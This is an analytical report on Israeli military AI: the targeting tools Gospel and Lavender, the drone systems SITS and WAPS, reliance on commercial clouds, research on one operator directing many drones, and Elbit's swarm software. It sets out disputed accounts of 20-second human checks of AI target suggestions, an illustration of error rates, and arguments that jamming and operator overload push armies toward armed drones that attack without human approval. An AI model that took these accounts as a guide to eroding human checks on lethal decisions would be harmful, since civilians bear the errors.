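The IDF first used Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, in an operation in Gaza in 2021. The IDF says the software combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to study. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, also describes Gospel as a tool for fixed targets such as buildings. However, The Jerusalem Post, summarizing an investigation by The Washington Post, calls it an "umbrella system" that took in estimates from several other algorithms. If that is right, Gospel isn't limited to buildings, and a mistake in one of those algorithms could affect its suggestions.

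Gospel's main attraction was speed. According to the London Review of Books, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, claimed that the new tools could supply at least 100 targets a day, twice as many as intelligence units used to find in a year.

In October 2023, the IDF needed far more targets than it had approved. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

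Fifteen thousand targets in 35 days is about 430 a day, over four times Kochavi's figure of 100. At his rate, the new tools would have supplied 3,500, less than a quarter of the total. The rest could have come from lists made before the war or from troops in the field, or the tools may have become faster, so the total alone does not show how many targets AI proposed.

Fire Factory is used after people have approved the targets. It calculates weapon loads, assigns aircraft and unmanned systems to targets and builds a strike plan, according to Egozi. Its errors would more often affect the choice of weapon than the choice of target, though too large a bomb can kill people nearby. The IDF has continued to automate this step. In Calcalist's *From drones to warnings*, a senior official said the IDF used AI in its 2026 war with Iran to plan missions, detect drones and make warnings to civilians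 more accurate.

### Lavender

Lavender, which dates from 2020, deals with people. Three people familiar with it told The Washington Post that it gave each person a score for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to The Jerusalem Post, these things could raise a score:

- being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant
- often changing addresses or phone numbers
- being named in Hamas files

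The IDF had trained the software on data about known members, including photos, phone records and social media connections, Fortune (2024) reported.

Some of these signs are weak evidence in a war. Hundreds of thousands of people in Gaza had to leave their homes, and many lost phones or borrowed them. A program trained in peacetime to associate frequent moves with fighters could raise the scores of displaced civilians. The IDF may have corrected for this, but it has not published how the scores worked or acknowledged that Lavender scores people.

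The best-known claims about Lavender come from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Abraham (2024) for *'Lavender'*, an investigation by +972 and Local Call. All six had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The table's claim about fixed numbers of civilians comes from a later film, *NAZA*, and the IDF's reply to it comes from Ben Kimon (2026), *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*.

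| Subject | What anonymous sources claim | What the IDF replies |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | A database that "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
| The human check | Often about 20 seconds, to make sure the target was male | An analyst must assess the intelligence, and an authorized officer must approve the target |
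| Errors | About 10% of cases | No published rate; the tools reduce the risk of errors |
| Civilians at risk | Automatic permission to risk 20 for a junior fighter and 200 for a senior commander | Its directives never gave automatic permission for a fixed number |

The IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. Analysts under pressure can ignore a rule that requires them to study every suggestion. The IDF's statement also refers to regulations "in force", so it is weak evidence of what commanders allowed in October 2023.

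The IDF's strongest denial is that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". This could be true even if all the officers' claims are correct, since a 20-second check still counts as a human in the loop. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Saving that time was a purpose of such software from the beginning. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, a brigadier general whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200 described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

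The officers also described a program called Where's Daddy?, which tracked marked people and signaled when they entered their family homes. They said the army preferred to bomb people at home because they were easier to find there. Bombing homes may have affected civilians more than Lavender's accuracy did, because even a correctly identified fighter is likely to be with relatives and neighbors at night.

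The IDF's denial about fixed numbers of acceptable civilian deaths is narrower than it first appears. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) says the IDF sometimes set a formula for how many civilian deaths per Hamas member were acceptable, but never treated it as automatic approval. So the dispute is less about whether such numbers existed than about whether officers treated them as permission. The article also says the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. This supports the IDF's claim that people kept some control late in the process, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone had checked the original target.

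### What a 10% error rate means

The officers' 10% figure could describe several things. To illustrate, suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for Gaza or Lavender.

The software correctly flags 27,000 fighters. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 970,000 adults, or 9,700 people, so 26% of the 36,700 names on the full list are wrong. The share is this high because there are 32 non-fighters for every fighter.

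Someone could describe this one program with at least four error rates:

| What "error rate" could mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fighters whom the software flags | 9,700 ÷ 970,000 | 1% |
| All adults whom it classifies wrongly | 12,700 ÷ 1,000,000 | 1.3% |
| Fighters whom it misses | 3,000 ÷ 30,000 | 10% |
| Flagged people who are not fighters | 9,700 ÷ 36,700 | 26% |

The last figure matters most for an officer deciding whether to bomb the people on the list. An official could truthfully quote the first figure to make the program sound safe.

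The reported 10% is probably the share of people marked by Lavender who were not affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The true number could be higher, depending on what the checkers counted as affiliation. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

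The rate also changes with the score at which the software adds someone to the list. If the officers in the example want more targets and lower the cutoff so that the software flags 95% of fighters and 3% of everyone else, the list gains 1,500 fighters and 19,400 people who are not fighters. Just over half of the list is then wrong, and a sample taken before the change would no longer give the correct rate. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with confidence levels as low as 80%. If those scores were accurate, about one in five people who scored 80% would not have been a legitimate target.

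A quick human check would still leave many of these errors in place. Suppose half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the original cutoff are women, all the fighters are men, and an officer rejects every woman. The check removes 4,850 mistakes, but 15% of the people left on the list are still wrongly flagged. In practice it would probably remove fewer mistakes, since software trained on fighters would mostly flag men.

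These error rates don't measure the share of civilians among the dead. A strike that kills the right fighter and nine civilian relatives involves no identification error, but nine of the ten dead are civilians. Common Dreams reports that classified IDF data obtained by two journalists imply that at least 83% of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces through May 2025 were civilians. That figure covers all weapons and targeting methods, so it can't be used to calculate Lavender's accuracy.

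### How much the investigations prove

Many of the reports on Israeli targeting trace back to one reporter, Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation and an earlier one. The earlier investigation drew on current and former intelligence personnel and described AI being used to generate more targets than ever before. Abraham shared the Lavender accounts with the Guardian before publication, so the Guardian's 2024 coverage is not fully independent confirmation. He then directed *NAZA* with Rachel Szor. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for the civilians it expects a strike to harm.

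In the film *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv over three years. Most were intelligence officers, and all demanded anonymity. The pair had used some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the 24 may include some of the six people in the Lavender investigation, and the two groups together may total fewer than 30 witnesses.

In its first response, when the documentary *NAZA* premiered in September 2026, the IDF rejected the film, saying that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served. In October it added that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about how commanders approved strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had taken part in final approvals and that it had checked their accounts against leaked classified documents and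 investigations of individual strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

The IDF's second objection is reasonable for claims about legal reviews or national strategy. It is much weaker for claims about Lavender, which is a tool for the early intelligence stages, because intelligence officers would know how long they spent on each name.

According to i24NEWS, the IDF has not released the number of civilians and fighters killed in the disputed strikes or said how often officers overrode AI recommendations. Its records on both could settle part of the argument. A low override rate could mean either that the software was accurate or that nobody checked its recommendations, so the IDF would also need to publish how long the reviews took.

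In April 2025 The New York Times reported on several AI tools, based on interviews with American and Israeli officials. One tool used the sound of a call to estimate the caller's location. Israel used it in late 2023 to look for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, but got only an approximate location. The strike on 31 October killed Biari and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians. The tool worked roughly as intended but was too imprecise for this use in a crowded area.

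Human Rights Watch (2024) studied four digital tools, including Gospel and Lavender, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that some of the evidence came from operational data the military had apparently posted online by mistake. Such data is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives, but it can't show whether a particular officer relied on a tool.

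Taken together, this is strong evidence that the IDF used AI to propose targets on a large scale, which it partly admits, and fairly strong evidence that some officers checked them very briefly. The evidence for a 10% error rate is much weaker, since it depends on anonymous accounts of a test that the IDF has not published.

Ben Daniel argues that accuracy is not the main problem, because an army that can approve thousands of strikes one at a time can cause enormous destruction even if each strike looks legal. This is a serious objection to judging AI by its error rate. His further claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI is doubtful, since armies destroyed whole cities long before AI existed. More plausibly, the software let the IDF bomb so heavily while still following a procedure that required a separate target for every strike.

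### SITS and WAPS

In early June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published an investigation of internal military documents titled *"Server in the Sky"*. The documents describe AI on the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900, large drones made by Elbit. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, summarizing the findings in *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), reported that the fleet was flying about five times as much as in normal times and had become a central "target generator" in Gaza and Lebanon.

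SITS (Server in the Sky) is a computer mounted on the drone. It analyzes sensor data, detects and classifies possible targets, and selects who should receive the information. Haaretz's English text, as quoted by The Canary (2026), a partisan British site, lists the command center, air force pilots and ground troops as recipients.

SITS can also manage several drones together. If a cloud blocks one drone's view of a target, or the drone has to avoid an air-defense missile, the software immediately assigns the tracking to another drone. A human controller could do the same by radio, but might lose sight of a moving car in the meantime.

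WAPS is a wide-area surveillance system with ten cameras. It lets one drone film about 80 square kilometers at once, more than a fifth of the Gaza Strip. Operators can also run the video backwards. After a rocket launch, for example, they could follow the crew members back to the house they had come from. But the recording would not show whether the people in the house knew about the rocket.

The documents also describe the use of drones against other drones. After Hezbollah's attacks exposed gaps in Israel's defenses and the military lost a large surveillance balloon in the north, the military combined SITS with a sensor system called Spectro to find and intercept hostile aircraft coming from Syria and Lebanon.

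Unlike Lavender, SITS makes some decisions without waiting for a person. Feedbagel's *AI-powered Israeli drones serve as 'Server in the Sky'*, a summary of the Haaretz article, quotes a statement that the server "provides recommendations and makes decisions". The decisions Kikar HaShabbat describes are about tracking and sharing information. Neither account mentions SITS firing a weapon by itself.

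The IDF told Haaretz that it uses AI only as an aid and that every strike requires an individual human assessment, but did not specify who makes that assessment. Elbit and the Defense Ministry declined to comment. An analyst with several hours can compare a suggestion with other intelligence, while a pilot or an infantry officer who gets an alert from SITS may have only seconds. The National reports that Israel gives what it calls "time constrained targets" a 20-second review after AI detects them. If SITS sends its detections straight to troops, it could shorten the official process considerably without removing the person at the end.

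### American cloud services and AI models

The IDF stores and processes part of its data on computers owned by American companies. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing internal company data and documents, that by March 2024 the IDF was using Microsoft and OpenAI AI almost 200 times as much as before the October 2023 attack. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

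The 200-fold rise could have started from a very low level, and it doesn't show how much of the use was related to bombing. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, among other things, and could then feed the results into its own targeting systems. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press about targeting mistakes that began with bad translations from Arabic to Hebrew. A general-purpose language model can therefore affect a strike even if its maker forbids military targeting and it never processes a list of targets.

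Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. That August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Unit 8200 sources said the recordings had helped prepare airstrikes. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, an interview with Abraham about his work, the interviewer also described the stored surveillance as material for planning strikes.

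Microsoft then opened a new review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the Defense Ministry. Smith said the review found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its own business records rather than the ministry's data, so it did not confirm what the recordings contained or how anyone used them. It kept its other contracts with Israel, including cybersecurity work.

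The decision showed that a supplier can withdraw such services during a war. It probably did not stop Israel from storing intelligence in foreign clouds. The Guardian reported at the time that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon instead. In November 2026 the Greek news site Skai.gr (2026) relayed a new Guardian report that Israeli intelligence services were uploading photographs, videos and other confidential material to Amazon's cloud.

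Israel also gets expertise from these companies through its reservists. Microsoft cannot prevent its Israeli employees from being called up, even if it cuts off access to its servers. Unit 8200 runs an innovation center called the Studio, where soldiers work on military AI with reservists who have jobs at Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to All Israel News.

The IDF has built some replacements for commercial AI. Its internal chatbot, Genie, answers questions about orders and missions, summarizes classified documents and describes what happens in videos, according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. It works at the highest levels of classification without sending data outside the military. Genie makes it harder for a foreign company to cut off the IDF's access to AI, but a wrong answer about a mission could still be dangerous.

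### Which of these systems will pass to the branch?

The IDF has not announced transferring any of these systems to the branch. Gospel and Lavender are tools for intelligence analysts, who work under the Intelligence Directorate's rules. Fire Factory is a tool for the people who plan air attacks.

SITS and WAPS are the systems most likely to move to the branch because they are part of unmanned aircraft. But the air force flies the Hermes drones and may keep both systems. It would also be hard to keep the branch out of targeting altogether. If it takes over software that coordinates drones, such as SITS, it may also become responsible for software that selects which people and vehicles the drones follow.

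## How one operator directs many machines

Most drones still have their own controllers and software, so each one often needs its own operator, according to Ynet's *Israeli startup eyesAtop builds unified drone platform for modern warfare*. The technical aim of a branch like Zamir's is for one operator to direct a group of drones, although Zamir does not appear to have said publicly how many machines a soldier should direct.

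RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" describes today's technology better than "swarm". The longer name is more accurate because "swarm" implies a group with nobody in charge, like bees, and a person still gives these machines their orders.

### From one order to many tasks

Suppose an infantry company with five drones wants to know who is in a block of six buildings before its soldiers enter. If each drone had its own pilot, the five pilots would have to agree over the radio who looks where. With group control, one operator and the software share the work in a repeating cycle. The details below come mostly from American and civilian research, because the IDF does not appear to have published its own procedure.

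1. A person sets the goal. The operator marks the block on a map, chooses a type of mission and adds limits such as a deadline or a no-fly zone. In one American project the operator picked from a library of ready-made "plays" and adjusted them, much as a quarterback does, the roboticist Julie Adams explained in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*.

2. Software splits the goal into tasks. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe a system with three layers. A tactic such as "overhead scan" divides the area into sections. Each section becomes an instruction to one machine, such as flying to a point while avoiding threats. Algorithms on board turn the instruction into steering.

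3. The software assigns the tasks, taking account of things like distance, battery charge and sensors. A drone with a thermal camera might get the unlit buildings.

4. It plans routes. In a simulator built by Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, each drone treats the air as a grid of 2.5-meter cubes and searches for a short path through the free ones.

5. The machines share what their sensors pick up. If one drone films a person on a roof, the position appears on a common map, and the operator doesn't have to pass it on.

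6. The software replans after a loss. Adams's team wrote a program that replaces drones with low batteries. If a building needs constant watching, the old drone stays until its replacement arrives. Otherwise it flies home at once.

7. The software returns some decisions to the person. It may be unable to settle them, as with an object it can't identify, or it may not be allowed to, as with a decision to fire. The operator's answer changes the plan, and the cycle starts again.

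### How machines bid for work

One common way to assign tasks is an auction. The software announces a task, each available machine replies with a bid, and the lowest bid wins. No money is involved, since a bid is just an estimate of cost, such as the minutes a drone would need to reach a building. These invented bids are for three drones and three buildings:

| | School | Garage | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
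| Drone A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Drone B | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Drone C | 8 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |

The software auctions the school first, and drone A wins with a bid of 2 minutes. Drone B then wins the garage with a bid of 6 minutes, which leaves the clinic to drone C. All three buildings have a drone after 6 minutes.

A better plan would have sent A to the garage and B to the school, so that every drone arrived within 4 minutes. A simple auction can miss such swaps because it settles one task at a time, but it needs little calculation and copes well with change. If drone B crashes, the software puts the garage up for auction again, and A can bid for it after finishing at the school.

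If a control station runs the auction, a drone behind a concrete building may never receive the announcement of a task. The system that Taranta and colleagues built originally used a bidding scheme, but in one field experiment, a company called Heron Systems replaced it with auctions that the machines ran among themselves. A machine could then take on work without a direct link to the control station, as long as it could reach another machine. This approach probably causes some duplication, because if the group splits into two halves that can't communicate, both may send a drone to the same building.

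Drones can also divide up work without an auction. In Xu and colleagues' simulator, they take turns choosing, and each picks the nearest unfinished wall with the fewest drones already on it.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to Taranta and colleagues, whose version of the formula is equivalent to this one:

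machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the machine.

Suppose a drone can search alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time. The formula gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones. While the operator helps one drone, the other nine keep searching, and the operator gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

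If the operator must also approve what the drone does next, and this raises the interaction time to 3 minutes, the operator can manage only 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 drones. Getting back to ten without shortening the approvals would require drones that can work alone for 27 minutes. If only one interaction in five needs an approval, the average interaction takes 1.4 minutes and the operator can manage about seven drones. How often a person has to approve an action can therefore matter as much as how capable the drones are.

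The formula assumes that the machines are alike, work independently and need help at regular intervals. It also assumes that the operator never tires and that any time lost switching between machines is counted in the interaction time. Two drones carrying a load together don't meet the assumption of independence, because the operator must attend to both at once.

The assumption that machines need help at regular intervals is probably the least realistic one in a war. If each of ten drones needed a person at random for a tenth of the time, two or more would need one at once about 26% of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that one person helping ten robots with a test-tube task would be busy only 31% of the time on average, but notes that this average doesn't limit how many alerts can come at once or how long a robot may wait.

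Measurements of how many robots one operator can control vary a lot. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and a colleague found that the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight in their own search task. *The road forward with swarm systems* notes that air traffic controllers, who train for years and work under strict rules, manage about a dozen aircraft at a time.

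### Experiments with people

Xu and colleagues tested six experienced drone pilots on a simulated inspection of five city buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the area as a miniature 3D model. Each pilot had three seven-minute sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. The researchers paused every session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

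| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The pilots kept a fairly good picture of the mission as the group grew, but they lost track of individual drones, mostly as the number rose from five to ten. This affects safety because a pilot who doesn't know that a drone has stopped can't intervene. With 15 drones, some pilots stopped trying to improve the plan and only reacted to alerts. One said that five would be comfortable and "15 I only do in a simulator".

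The total number of points covered still rose with the number of drones, from about 198 to 382 and then 482. Output per drone fell at 15 drones, perhaps partly because they were running out of points to cover. By the end, they had covered about 90% of the 532 points.

Before the main study, the researchers estimated a fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, of 10.6. They based this on how often each drone would need help and how long that help took. They call the figure an upper bound because delays and poor video in a real operation would lengthen each interaction. They treat 5 to 10 drones as the practical range. Even that range is optimistic for combat, because the study had six pilots and no enemy.

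Real groups also change size when drones crash or reinforcements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but participants tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change. When the group grew by eight drones, accuracy fell. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may therefore do worse than one who had that many from the start. The evidence is indirect, since the participants only watched, and software would normally report a missing drone.

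The largest trials with real machines were part of OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that held its final exercise in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker used body sensors to estimate the workload of a "swarm commander" in charge of more than 100 air and ground robots. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, yet the commander completed the missions. Adams said the overloads lasted three to five minutes and typically came in stressful conditions, such as a day with winds of 29 miles an hour.

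Another OFFSET team, Taranta and colleagues, had one user control 174 machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But the team also had a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who watched the network and repaired faults remotely, a logistics officer, and field staff who launched and recovered the machines. The researchers expect to need fewer field staff as the technology improves. For an army short of people, though, the useful number is machines per member of the whole crew, which was much lower than 174.

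The gap between ten machines and 174 comes mostly from how the operator gives orders. A one-minute order sent to 20 machines takes three seconds of the operator's time per machine. This works well for searching an area, where all 20 can follow the same plan, but badly for approving strikes, because each target needs its own judgment about who is there and who else might be hurt. A soldier could plausibly send 100 drones to search a town, but could not carefully approve 100 attacks in the same few minutes.

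### Elbit's Legion-X and Dominion-X

Elbit, which already supplies the IDF with drones, has shown software for directing groups of unmanned systems since at least 2022. That June it demonstrated Legion-X at an arms fair in Paris, with a live video link to Israel. Company representatives said a person could send a mixed group of unmanned systems on a mission together, Williams (2022) reported. A year later, a reporter for Breaking Defense (2023) watched drones rise from containers in a field in central Israel while two six-wheeled robots rolled forward. One robot launched a drone on a cable, and the other carried a machine gun.

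Legion-X is also the basis for HuntAir-X, a system for coordinating surveillance drones, according to Rozouvan in *Israel's Ministry of Defense creates AI and Autonomy Administration*. Elbit Systems' *HuntAIR-X* describes a platoon kit of five drones, four that observe and one that marks targets with a laser, which together cover about one square kilometer. Five is also the number of drones that most of the professional pilots in Xu and colleagues' study considered realistic.

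Elbit launched Dominion-X, which it called an operating system for unmanned machines, in February 2025, according to EDR Magazine's *Elbit Systems Unveils Dominion-X* (2025). According to Elbit's brochure *Dominion-X* (2025), the operator enters the type, time and place of the mission, the software recommends which machines and equipment to use and plots the routes, and the operator can change the approved plan. The brochure's mission types include patrol, mapping and "seek and strike". Elbit's Dominion-X product page adds that the machines can keep working without a constant connection to the control system.

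On 9 September 2026, a day after Zamir's speech in Haifa, Elbit presented Dominion-X again as the core of what it calls "One2Many" operations. CTech's *Elbit unveils FUSE to coordinate swarms of autonomous systems on the battlefield* describes the idea as coordinating whole formations instead of having an operator control each vehicle. Elbit's press release, republished in Drones' *One2Many*, makes three main technical claims:

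- Dominion-X works without satellite navigation.
- It supports automatic target recognition, in which software looks for objects such as vehicles in sensor data, and homing, in which a weapon steers itself to a target.
- Air and ground machines exchange mission data through a shared network.

Elbit's release does not specify how many machines each operator directs, mentioning only "large numbers". A headline on Euronews's Arabic site describes one soldier leading dozens of drones and robots. Elbit also reports more than a million flight hours and 100,000 hours of autonomous ground operation, but those totals cover all the products in the range and don't show how often one person was directing a group.

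Elbit's announcement covers recognizing a target and steering a weapon into it, but not the decision to attack. Elbit does not claim that Dominion-X decides when to fire, as the Russian technology site SecurityLab pointed out, nor does it promise that a person approves every shot. Rozouvan understood that TerminaThor, one of Elbit's drone-dropped munitions, needs a human in the loop before it engages a target, but that statement was about a single product. An IDF officer said in June that a person stays in the loop for "pulling the trigger", so the IDF could use Dominion-X for everything up to that point.

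Other recent tests show what role the operator might play. In a live-fire demonstration reported by the Israeli site iHLS, one operator selected three targets on a screen, and three small drones divided the targets among themselves and struck at the same time. In a US Army test in July 2026, a helicopter crew gave a group of ALTIUS-700 drones a general task. According to SecurityLab, a person controlled both the choice of target and the final stage of the strike. The American arrangement takes more of the operator's time, but it leaves a chance to stop an attack if a child walks into view.

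The IDF has not announced that the new branch will use Dominion-X. Walla described "algorithms that replace operators" as part of a new concept shared by Elbit and the IDF. This suggests that the two have similar goals, but it is not evidence of a contract.

### Jamming, lost links and mistaken targets

An enemy can jam the satellite signals that a drone uses to find its position. The drone can fall back on motion sensors, which estimate its position from its movements, but small errors add up over time. It can also compare its camera images with a stored map, although smoke, darkness or fresh rubble can make them hard to match. Elbit's claim that its system works without satellites is therefore plausible, but a useful test would measure how far a drone drifts after 20 minutes over a ruined street.

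Jamming is especially bad for group control because it can affect every machine at once. In Xu and colleagues' simulator, a drone that loses its position normally stops and waits for the pilot. Pilots took about 38 seconds on average to take over a drone and move it by hand. If a jammer stopped ten drones together, one pilot would need more than six minutes to move them all, nearly as long as a whole session in the experiment. The fan-out formula is based on average conditions, so it would overestimate how many drones one pilot could handle during jamming like this.

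The radio links between the machines and the operator are a separate weakness. The OFFSET teams lost contact with robots among concrete buildings, where Taranta and colleagues found large "dead zones" in their Wi-Fi coverage. They switched to a mesh network, in which each machine can relay messages for the others. A mesh can route messages around walls, but a strong jammer can still block it.

Engineers have to decide in advance what a machine does when it loses its link to the operator. A drone mapping a street can finish the job and return with the images. An armed drone that needs a person's approval to attack has to let its target go, so enemy jamming can make it useless. This creates military pressure to let armed drones attack without that approval.

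One drone's misidentification can also spread through a group. Suppose its software mistakes a water tank on a truck for a rocket launcher and adds it to the shared map. Four other drones may then follow the truck, and the operator sees five machines tracking a launcher. The operator could take this as strong confirmation, even though all five rely on the same mistake. Having each drone classify the truck from its own pictures could reduce this risk, though five copies of the same program might make the same error.

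Trials can easily understate how hard it is for robots to identify people correctly. In the OFFSET exercises, Taranta and colleagues' robots could detect AprilTags, printed markers similar to QR codes, and interact with the scenario through Bluetooth beacons. That was reasonable for testing coordination, but recognizing a printed marker is far easier than telling a fighter from a civilian.

Operator overload makes all these failures worse, because the operator is supposed to catch them. It also gives the operator a reason to approve requests quickly. If each drone works alone for 9 minutes, the fan-out formula gives one operator 4 drones when each approval takes three minutes and 28 when it takes 20 seconds. An army that judges its system by the number of machines per soldier will be tempted to cut the time for checks. Intelligence officers have already described 20-second checks of Lavender's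 suggestions by people who were not also supervising drones.

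## The Defense Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration

The AI and Autonomy Administration, which opened on 31 December 2024, leads the Defense Ministry's research on AI and autonomy software. It is the "hub" in the Defense News headline. The administration does not command troops.

### How Zamir created it

Zamir became the ministry's director general in February 2023 and very probably had the administration in mind from the start. The headline of the Israel Ministry of Defense's 23 February press release, *New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI* (2023), also mentions robotics and autonomous technology. In May, Zamir told the Herzliya Conference, an annual security forum, that the ministry was forming an organization for military robotics and that its research budget for the field was the largest ever. CTech's *Our mission is to turn the State of Israel*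 reports that the ministry declined to give figures for AI, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the record budget was.

The office opened 22 months after the ministry first announced it. The war that began in October 2023 probably caused part of the delay. Greenberg lists the huge call-up of reservists among the reasons for the office, but the ministry had announced the plan more than seven months before the call-up, so the war more likely made an existing plan urgent.

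Zamir spoke on 10 December 2024 at a defense technology summit that DDR&D ran with Tel Aviv University. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *AI Isn't Just Another Innovation* (2024), he predicted two kinds of combat unit: mixed units, in which soldiers and unmanned systems fight together, and "fully autonomous units operating as one, capable of making their own decisions".

CTech blurred this distinction by describing the autonomous units as part of the mixed ones. The ministry's version is probably closer to what he said. When he announced the branch in Haifa 21 months later, he again spoke of machines working either beside crewed teams or on independent missions. If he still had the same two kinds of unit in mind, he may have meant more than remote control by "independent".

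But his 2024 forecast was for ten to fifteen years ahead, and he said Israel would keep strengthening its existing forces in the near term. Amir Baram, his successor as director general, made a similar forecast on 2 December 2026, saying "all wars may be led by robots in 10 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*.

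### What the office is supposed to do

The ministry gave the Administration responsibility for "research, development, and force build-up" in AI and autonomous systems for every service. The Administration brings together experts from the IDF's technology units, universities, defense companies and startups. Brig. Gen. (ret.) Daniel Gold, the head of DDR&D, wanted to put everyone "from researchers to operators under one roof", according to the ministry.

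"Force build-up" is the vaguest part of the mandate. In the IDF it includes training and doctrine, which a research office would be poorly suited to run. Here it probably means helping to turn research into equipment that soldiers can use. The office's other English name, PEO, supports this reading, because American program executive offices manage both the development and purchase of weapons.

The Administration is outside the military chain of command, but the IDF was involved from the beginning. Maj. Gen. Eyal Harel, then the head of the IDF's planning directorate, attended the opening ceremony. DDR&D also has serving officers in senior jobs. *Israel's new AI initiative is set to enhance its military edge* names Brig. Gen. Yehuda Elmakias as the head of DDR&D's research and development unit in January 2025, and Brig. Gen. Benny Aminov held a similar post by December 2025.

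DDR&D also has separate administrations for missile defense, for space and satellites, and for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), according to CTech. Zamir called the AI administration the ministry's first new one in more than two decades, so the UAV administration is presumably older. The ministry's founding statement does not explain how the two divide the work, but the UAV administration may have kept the large drones while the AI administration took software and ground robots.

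### How an idea becomes equipment

Suppose soldiers keep losing small drones in tunnels because the radio signal fades around the first bend, and an engineer thinks software could bring the drones back without a signal. This table shows how that idea would move through the process. The steps are simplified and inferred from each organization's role, and a real project might skip or repeat some.

| Step | What happens | Who probably leads |
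|---|---|---|
| Operational need | Units report the losses, and officers write down what a better drone must do | The IDF |
| Research funding | A university or company receives money to find out whether the idea can work | The Administration |
| Prototype | A company builds a few drones | The company, under a contract with the Administration |
| Field trial | Soldiers fly the drones in a real tunnel | The Administration and the IDF together |
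| Purchase | The ministry orders several hundred | DDR&D or the Defense Procurement Directorate |
| Delivery | The drones arrive, and soldiers learn to fly and repair them | The company, then the IDF |

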